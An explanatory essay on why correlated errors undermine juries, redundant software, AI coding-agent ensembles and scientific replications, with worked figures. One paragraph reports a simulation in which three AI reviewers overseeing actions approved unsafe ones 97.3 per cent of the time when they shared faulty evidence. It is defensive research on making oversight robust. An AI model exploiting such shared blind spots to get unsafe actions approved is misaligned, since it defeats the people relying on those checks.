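To see what happens as such a group grows, suppose the reviewers who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time all read the same data. The data are sound for 80 per cent of claims, and on these each reviewer errs 10 per cent of the time. The data are misleading for the other 20 per cent, and on these each errs 60 per cent of the time. Each reviewer is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). The reviewers' errors are independent for claims of either kind, but across all claims they have a correlation of 0.25.

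| Reviewers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with shared data | Effective votes with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.3% | 2.5 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 15.1% | 3.1 |
| 101 | almost 0 | 19.6% | 3.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 20% | 4 |

The first few extra reviewers help by outvoting individual mistakes. Beyond five, adding reviewers mainly makes the majority follow misleading data more reliably. A panel of unlimited size is wrong whenever the data mislead, so it does no better than one reviewer. The effective number of votes still keeps rising, because it measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from claim to claim, not how often that share exceeds one half. Reading "3.9 effective votes" as "about as reliable as four independent reviewers" would be badly wrong here.

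If reviewers are independent only once the data are fixed, Condorcet's theorem requires each of them to be right more than half the time whatever the data are, including when the data are misleading. Holding more of the shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that every reviewer meets this requirement in every case.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem replaces that requirement with a weaker one. A voter's chance of being right must be 60 per cent at least as often as it is 40 per cent, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below one half. Larger groups then do better, though they remain fallible. The reviewers in the table fail this test because their chance of being right is 40 per cent for a fifth of claims and never 60 per cent. If misleading data fooled each of them 90 per cent of the time, they would pass,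 and adding reviewers would steadily lower the error rate from 26 per cent for one reviewer towards 20 per cent.

In both versions, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of claims for which the data are misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very large group as "as good as the facts". Halving that share would halve the error rate of a very large panel, which adding reviewers could not do.

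*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a simulation of three AI reviewers, two of whom must approve an action. When a fault affected evidence that all three relied on, the group approved unsafe actions 97.3 per cent of the time. Changing which models the reviewers nominally ran on cut this only to 96.8 per cent, while giving them separate routes to the evidence cut it to 6.7 per cent. Separate routes also made the reviewers disagree far more often, which would alert a human supervisor that something was wrong. The simulation had the shared fault built in, so these figures illustrate the argument but do not test it on real models.

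### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A correlation of 0.25 between reviewers' errors can come from shared data or from other sources, and the source affects how reliable the majority is. In each of the following panels, every reviewer is wrong 20 per cent of the time and every pair of reviewers has that error correlation.

- If the reviewers all adopt one colleague's opinion on a random quarter of claims and judge the rest independently, a very large majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time.
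- If half the claims are so easy that nobody errs, and each reviewer independently errs on 40 per cent of the rest, a very large majority is always right.
- If the reviewers share data as in the table, a very large majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, proves that for any error rate e below one half and any correlation ρ from 0 to 1, there are committees of every size whose majority is wrong at least ρe of the time. In the first panel, ρe is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 per cent. Someone who knows only the error rate and the correlation therefore cannot promise a lower figure, however large the committee. The survey also adapts an upper bound of Ladha's, which rests on Cantelli's inequality. For a very large panel with these figures, the upper bound on the majority's error rate is 31 per cent, which is higher than a single reviewer's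 20 per cent.

Even for three judges, pairwise correlations can leave out what matters most. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares two panels of three in which each member is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. The table shows one way these rates can arise from four equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Who is wrong in the first panel | Who is wrong in the second panel |
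|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, every pair of members has an error correlation of zero, so the effective-votes formula gives three effective votes for each panel. But all three members are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first panel and never in the second.

Chen studies systems that pick one answer from several models, whether by voting or by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. Such a system fails whenever every model is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. That share is 75 per cent for the first panel and 100 per cent for the second. Chen proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine this share for three or more models, so one has to count how often they all fail together.

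The second panel is ideal when an experiment or a proof checker can pick out the right answer, because someone on the panel always has it. But the first panel is far better if the members have to decide by voting, since its majority is wrong on one kind of question in four, compared with three in four for the second.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Advocates of diverse groups often cite another result, which concerns numerical predictions. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ the prediction of member i, and c the average of all the predictions. The diversity prediction theorem, which Hong and Page also present, states that

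(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the predictions. This follows from writing sᵢ − θ as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because the differences sᵢ − c sum to zero. Romaniega notes that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

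Since the spread cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. The table gives the squared errors for some examples with two predictions and a true value of 100.

| Predictions | Crowd's prediction | Average individual error | Spread | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 and 104 | 101 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
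| 90 and 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 and 120 | 110 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 128 and 134 | 131 | 970 | 9 | 961 |

A larger spread can accompany either a smaller or a larger crowd error, even though the spread has a minus sign in the theorem. Romaniega argues that the two terms on the right are not independent, because changing a prediction changes both, and the identity holds whether the crowd's error goes up or down. Moving from the first row to the second or to the third raises the spread from 9 to 100, but in one case the crowd becomes exactly right and in the other its error grows a hundredfold. In Romaniega's own example, the spread more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes more than forty times larger.

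According to Romaniega, Page made this mistake in a lecture by saying that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its diversity is small. The equation requires only that the average individual error be much larger than the diversity, however large the diversity is. Page was more careful in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, writing that if three students must be chosen from a class to make a prediction, choosing the most diverse three makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate three, because a very diverse group must have an even higher average error.

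The spread is also the only one of the three quantities that a group can calculate without knowing the truth. It is the same in the first and last rows of the table, although one crowd is out by 1 and the other by 31. An error that all members share moves every prediction by the same amount, so it does not change the spread.

More diversity reliably helps if individual accuracy stays the same. Suppose again that the members' errors average zero, with variance σ² and correlation ρ. Over many problems, the average individual squared error is σ² and the average spread is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n. Subtracting the second from the first gives the crowd's average squared error, σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which is the variance that led to the formula for effective votes. With σ² fixed, lowering the correlation reduces this error by as much as it raises the spread. But a laboratory that recruits someone with an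 unusual method cannot assume σ² will stay fixed, so it has to check the accuracy of the newcomer's results separately.

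## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

The formulas for juries and forecasts require the correlation between people's errors, which is unknown for most groups. Software engineers have measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They can ask many programmers to write the same program without conferring, run each version a million times and count the failures.

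In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates hoped that voting would replace much of the usual testing.

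By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways had a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Such a pair can catch an error that only one program makes, but it misses the error when both programs give the same wrong output.

### The launch interceptor experiment

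In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave a specification for part of an anti-missile system to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The program had to check 15 conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor.

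The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

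Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

| Programs that failed together | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

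Shared teaching at one university cannot explain these joint failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them differ in borderline cases. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero. They forgot that the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

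However, programs with the same fault do not always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that apparently different mistakes led to correlated failures because certain inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution.

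### Objections and a reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming. They said that the specification was only six pages long, that nobody had required a development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found very few identical faults.

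In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Programs in one of these experiments had an average failure rate of 27 per cent, although the test inputs may have been unusually hard. Knight and Leveson's 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. The latest UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

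The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected independence. It remains unclear whether professionals writing much larger programs would share as many mistakes, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the 1986 experiment shared several faults with other participants.

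Knight and Leveson found that voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004 per cent of inputs on average, about one-seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

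### How difficulty correlates errors

Programmers can fail together even if nothing connects them except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a short argument. Imagine everyone who might be asked to write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. This measures the input's difficulty. If two programmers are picked independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

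probability that one program fails = E[θ]

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independence would give E[θ]². Since a variance is never negative, the true figure is at least that large, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a million inputs are hard.

| | Inputs | θ | Expected failures of one program | Expected failures of both |
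|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 990,000 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,099 | 100 |

If failures were independent, the two programs would fail together on 1.2 inputs, but they fail together on 100. For any particular input, one program's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. But if the input is unknown, a failure makes it likely that the input is one of the hard ones, which raises the other program's chance of failing from 0.1 to 9 per cent. The error correlation is only 0.09, yet it removes most of the benefit of voting. A majority of three programs would fail on about 280 inputs, compared with 4 if failures were independent.

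In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, where the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, it takes 17 versions to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. If more than half of all programmers would write programs that fail on certain inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail on those inputs, just as adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the data are misleading.

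Correlated errors are therefore weak evidence that people think alike, because a problem with a few hard parts would produce them anyway. The model is of little use for judging any particular pair of programs, which might fail on entirely different inputs. It also cannot predict how well voting will work on a new project, since nobody knows θ in advance.

### Deliberately different methods

An input's difficulty depends partly on how people approach it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each development method its own difficulty function. If one programmer uses method A and the other uses method B, then

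probability that both fail = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is a covariance, so unlike a variance it can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose θ for method A is 0.2 on half of the 10,000 hard inputs and 0.0001 on the other half, and the reverse is true for method B. Each program still fails about 1,100 times in a million, but the expected number of joint failures falls from 100 to 0.2, which is below the 1.2 that independence would give.

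Two such methods may be hard to find. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says the covariance is probably not negative in practice, but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is still the worst case. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The rate at which a mixed pair fails together is therefore no higher than the average of the rates for the two same-method pairs. A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs written by the better method if the other method is bad enough.

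Airbus required the teams that wrote flight control software for its A320 to use different methods. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise share.

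### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare largely because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and correct code. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five agent systems, and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

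This looks milder than the tenfold excess in 1986, but the failures were more concentrated. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In 1986, no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail.

The main mistake, made in many programs, was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The first can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), it has a radius of 4.25, although a circle of radius 2 contains all three. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures involving angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a geometrical error.

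Changing the agent system or the language reduced shared failures only a little. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55 per cent of pairs from different systems. The figures were 63 per cent for pairs in the same language and 55 per cent for pairs in different languages.

Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. About four-fifths of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which had failed 10,469 times. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when a group included two or more of the 18 programs that had made it, and those groups failed on all 419 inputs.

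### Changing the model, language and prompt

Ron and colleagues obtained only one program from each combination of agent system, model and language, so they could not compare repeated attempts by the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares such attempts for twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and prompt. There were five languages and three prompts. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and the third asked for something unconventional. The researchers discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed basic tests.

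The researchers scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected number of shared failures is 0.9, and a pair that shares all three scores 3. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

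Those averages do not show that the models have the same habits, because the calculation treats all tests in a category as equally hard, and by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, any variation in difficulty would raise the score. Comparing different kinds of pair is more informative. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Using the same prompt raised the score by only 0.03. Programming language had a moderate effect. Pairs of Python programs scored 2.34, while pairs of one Python and one Java program scored 1.88.

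Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem about connected areas of a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored its layout. Counting shared failures can therefore understate how similar the reasoning behind the programs is.

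Voting raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test on a problem, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The table shows what share the groups achieved of the improvement expected if their programs had failed independently.

| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
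| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different prompts | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and each of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with more copies of itself. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 per cent of the possible improvement with three programs and 69 per cent with five. The study did not include the largest models. Its stronger models had more distinctive failures than its weaker ones, but each model's own attempts still tended to fail together.

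No mixture was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 combined with GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest pairing. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using any one of them would have been at least as good as voting. But establishing that took a million tests against a reference program, and a team with a trustworthy reference program would not need to vote.

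## What makes a replication independent

Few scientists have anything like a trustworthy reference program to check their results against. When they doubt a result, they usually repeat the study, but the second study can go wrong for the same reason as the first. Whether a repeat avoids this, and so counts as an independent replication, depends on what the researchers changed.

In a direct replication, researchers apply the original method to new data. In a conceptual replication, they test the same claim by a different method. A direct replication by another laboratory can show that the original result came from chance, a slip in the procedure or selective analysis, but not from a fault in the method, which both studies share. Teams that separately reanalyse one dataset change even less, so they can find mistakes in the calculations but usually not in the data.

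A conceptual replication can expose a faulty method, but its failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a drug slows tumours in mice but has no effect on tumour cells in a dish. The result in mice may be wrong, or the drug may work through the immune system, which the dish lacks. Researchers can also dismiss such a failure as a bad test and leave it unpublished, so conceptual replications may look more successful than they are.

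### Neutrinos and a badly connected cable

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, near Geneva, and covered the 730 kilometres in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would have taken. The team had timed more than 15,000 of them and found no fault after months of checks, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*.

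One possible source of error was the length of the beam pulses. CERN's accelerator released protons for 10,500 nanoseconds at a time, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a particular neutrino. OPERA therefore compared the whole pattern of departure times with the whole pattern of arrival times. To test whether this comparison had caused the anomaly, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, which let the team match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty neutrinos gave the same result as before. In November 2011 CERN correctly said that this ruled out one potential source of error. The test did not rule out errors in the detector or the clock, because OPERA had used the same ones again.

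The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes two faults in the experiment's timing. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a time signal through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock underground. A badly connected cable let too little light through, so the clock registered each signal about 73 nanoseconds late and gave arrival times that were too early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, made arrival times too late by up to 74 nanoseconds, which offset part of the first error. After the team corrected both, neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds ahead of light in the main data and 1.9 nanoseconds behind it in the short-pulse data, both within the margin of error.

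OPERA did use independent checks. Physicists measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 by sending signals in both directions, and again in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock between the two ends. The two methods agreed and were right at the time, but the cable problem began in August 2008. In 2011 Germany's national metrology institute checked the GPS link between CERN and Gran Sasso, and the link was sound. The fault was further along the timing chain, in a part the institute had not checked.

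The physicists could date the fault because some muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, pass through both OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The gap between the two detectors' times for the same muon jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. These data, which nobody had collected to study neutrinos, provided a check on OPERA's clock that did not depend on the beam or on any assumption about neutrino speed.

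A third detector in the laboratory, ICARUS, recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that on average they arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light. ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA. It used the same beam, the same record of departure times and the same GPS link, so an error in any of these would have affected both experiments. But its time signal did not go through OPERA's master clock and so avoided the faulty connection. This made its seven neutrinos better evidence than the 15,000 timed through that connection. By June 2012 new measurements from four Gran Sasso experiments, including OPERA, all agreed with the speed of light.

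The ICARUS team had also tested the claim without timing anything. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose energy on the way, partly by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. The team looked for such pairs, found none, and concluded that any excess over the speed of light was at most 2.5 parts in 100 million, about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. This result depended on Cohen and Glashow's theory being correct, but not on an accurate clock.

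An independent measurement is of little use if it is too imprecise to distinguish between the competing results. An earlier experiment, MINOS, had sent neutrinos over almost the same distance with separate equipment, and measured their speed as 51 parts per million above that of light, with an uncertainty of 29. This was compatible with both the speed of light and OPERA's figure of about 24 parts per million above it, so it could not show which was correct.

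### How much a second positive adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a shared flaw reduces the value of a replication. Suppose 20 per cent of a field's hypotheses are true. A sound study detects a true effect 80 per cent of the time and, when there is no effect, gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. There is also a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that produces a positive result whether or not the hypothesis is true.

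A true hypothesis then gives a positive result with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and a false one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. After one positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

0.2 × 0.82 / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.145) = 0.59

Suppose a second study is also positive. If it uses a different method with its own 10 per cent chance of a flaw, the two results are conditionally independent, so the probability of two positives is 0.82² if the hypothesis is true and 0.145² if it is false. The probability that the hypothesis is true rises to 0.89. If the second study uses the same method, either both studies have the flaw or neither does. The probability of two positives is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.676 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.102 if it is false, and the probability that the hypothesis is true rises only to 0.62.

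| Positive results, with no negatives | Hypothesis true, if flaws are separate | Hypothesis true, if any flaw is shared | Chance that the shared flaw is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

If the studies may share a flaw that always produces a positive result, a third positive makes the hypothesis less likely to be true than it was after two. Ten sound studies would all detect a true effect only 11 per cent of the time, so ten positives in a row suggest that the studies are flawed. Flawed studies provide no evidence about the hypothesis, so its probability falls back towards the original 20 per cent.

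A negative result can then be reassuring. The flaw in the example always produces a positive result, so a single negative among the three studies rules it out. With two positives and one negative, the probability that the hypothesis is true is 0.93, compared with 0.58 when all three are positive. If flawed studies were positive only nine times in ten, the gap would narrow to 0.75 versus 0.65.

The example also shows why a high replication rate can mislead. After one positive result, a second study has a 78 per cent chance of being positive if it shares any flaw in the first, and 54 per cent if its flaws are separate. A field that always repeated studies by the same method would report more successful replications, but each one would be weaker evidence for the original finding.

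*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) defines a study's leverage as the ratio of its power to its false-positive rate. One positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by this number. In the example, a sound study has a leverage of 16, so positive results from two independent sound studies would multiply the odds by 256. The possibility of a flaw reduces the first study's leverage to about 5.7. If the second study would share any such flaw, its positive result multiplies the odds by only another 1.17.

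Larger samples do not remove a bias that studies share. Pollanen considers observational studies that all leave out the same confounder, a factor that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. As the sample grows, such a study becomes almost certain to find a significant association whether or not there is a causal effect. Its leverage, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of a causal effect, therefore falls towards 1, which would leave the odds unchanged.

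### Unanimous witnesses

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. They took their error rates from experiments with staged crimes, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and, by the team's estimate, an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They then assumed that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at biased line-ups pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

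If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt then peaks at about 94 per cent, with three unanimous witnesses. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. In the line-up model, the probability of guilt is barely above one half when 23 witnesses are unanimous. Unlike these witnesses, real judges hear the same arguments and discuss them, so their unanimity could have other causes.

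Unanimity is suspicious only when sound tests would often disagree. In the example with a shared flaw, if a sound study had a power of 0.99 rather than 0.8, ten positives would be unsurprising for a true hypothesis, and the hypothesis's probability would be 0.70 instead of 0.33. It still could not approach certainty, because ten positives would be unsurprising for a flawed method too. If a flawed test can still partly distinguish true hypotheses from false ones, confidence falls as the flaw becomes likely but recovers once there are enough results for even the weaker test to be informative.

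### When varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers call the idea behind these examples the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. A classic case is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Perrin obtained similar values with several quite different techniques, which would have been a strange coincidence if each had been wrong in its own way.

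In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree, and warned that such agreement can be illusory when the ways are not really independent. Independence is hard to judge in advance, as early measurements of the speed of light show. They came from four different methods but agreed on a value that was too low.

The thesis also has exceptions. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed a model in which an instrument is either reliable, and always right, or useless, and gives positives at a fixed rate whatever the truth. They compared two positive results from one instrument with one positive from each of two instruments. In both cases in the table, the hypothesis has a 20 per cent chance of being true and each instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable.

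| How often a useless instrument gives a positive | Hypothesis true after two positives from one instrument | Hypothesis true after one positive from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the less varied evidence, two positives from one instrument, is stronger. A useless instrument would give two positives only once in a hundred, so two in a row are good evidence that the instrument works. With two instruments, each has given only one positive, and either could still be useless. In the second row, a useless instrument often gives two positives, so a repeat test is weak evidence that the instrument works, and a positive from a second instrument adds more.

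One instrument can beat two in this model only if it is more likely to be useless than reliable, which is rare for equipment that scientists have chosen to use. But François Claveau and Olivier Grenier showed in 2019 that in models where independence is a matter of degree, the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be reliable. They concluded that it is at best a rule of thumb.

Repeating a test with the same equipment reveals a fault that makes the results erratic, but not one that shifts every result by about the same amount. OPERA's cable delayed the signal by nearly the same amount for more than three years, so timing more neutrinos could only make the wrong answer more precise.

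### Repeats by the original team

A team that repeats its own study usually keeps the same equipment, procedures and habits of analysis. In 2012 Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty examined articles published in 100 leading psychology journals since 1900. Only about 1 per cent were replications. Most of these reported success, but success was significantly less common when none of the original authors took part.

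One innocent explanation for part of this difference is that the original authors know best how to run the study. But they also have the most to lose from publishing a failure. As in the Bayesian example, a flaw shared with the original study would also raise the success rate, so the higher rate does not show that the original authors' replications are more reliable.

Better evidence comes from cases where outsiders later tested the same findings. In 2015 a large collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies, some from articles that already included repeats by their own authors. Protzko and Schooler (2020) describe Kunert's reanalysis, which found that the number of these internal repeats did not predict whether an outside team could replicate the effect. If the repeats had been independent evidence, findings with more of them should have replicated more often. Kunert's result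 was taken as a sign of questionable research practices, which a team could use in its repeats as easily as in its first study.

Outside teams obtained a significant result in the same direction as the original in 36 per cent of the 100 cases. They generally used materials from the original authors and samples large enough to detect the original effects. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the teams' experience and expertise did, which counts against the idea that the outsiders were simply less skilled.

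Pollanen shows that a rate this low can occur even if no one behaved badly. Suppose 10 per cent of the hypotheses psychologists tested were true and the original studies had a power of 0.35. Then 44 per cent of the significant findings would be true. Replications with a power of 0.75 would succeed in 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.56 × 0.05, or 36 per cent of cases. Other combinations of assumptions give the same figure, so the match does not establish this explanation. Similar projects succeeded in about 61 per cent of replications in laboratory economics and about 62 per cent for social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*.

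Replication rates also depend on how success is defined. A large replication project published in *Nature* in April 2026 reported its outcomes by statistical significance, effect size and twelve other measures, each with different assumptions. None of these measures can detect a flaw in materials that the original study and the replication both used. Separate teams with their own samples can also share other faults, as the candidate-gene studies of depression did.

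### Fifty thousand claims about drugs and genes

Measuring how much independence matters requires many published claims and a way to check them that does not rely on the people who made them. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) found both in biomedicine. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, they took 51,292 claims, from 3,363 papers, that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. They checked these against LINCS L1000, an experiment in which robots exposed many kinds of human cells to thousands of substances, at various doses and durations, and measured how genes responded.

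A claim counted as replicated if L1000 showed an effect in the same direction. Since there are only two directions, about half the claims would match by chance. The researchers estimated the exact rate by pairing claims with L1000 results at random. Overall, 55.6 per cent of claims matched, compared with 50.3 per cent by chance. The researchers then focused on the 21,181 claims for which L1000 gave a consistent answer across different conditions. The table shows how much more often these matched than expected by chance.

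| Support in the literature | Matches above the chance rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usually one paper | 19.0% | 16.9–21.2% |
| About two papers | 16.2% | 9.8–22.9% |
| About three papers | 34.5% | 20.2–50.3% |
| About seven papers | 45.5% | 21.8–74.2% |

These are relative increases. Claims in the first row matched 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 50.5 per cent expected by chance. If the chance rate was also near 50 per cent in the last row, roughly 73 per cent of those claims matched. A second supporting paper made no measurable difference, and the benefit appeared only with three or more.

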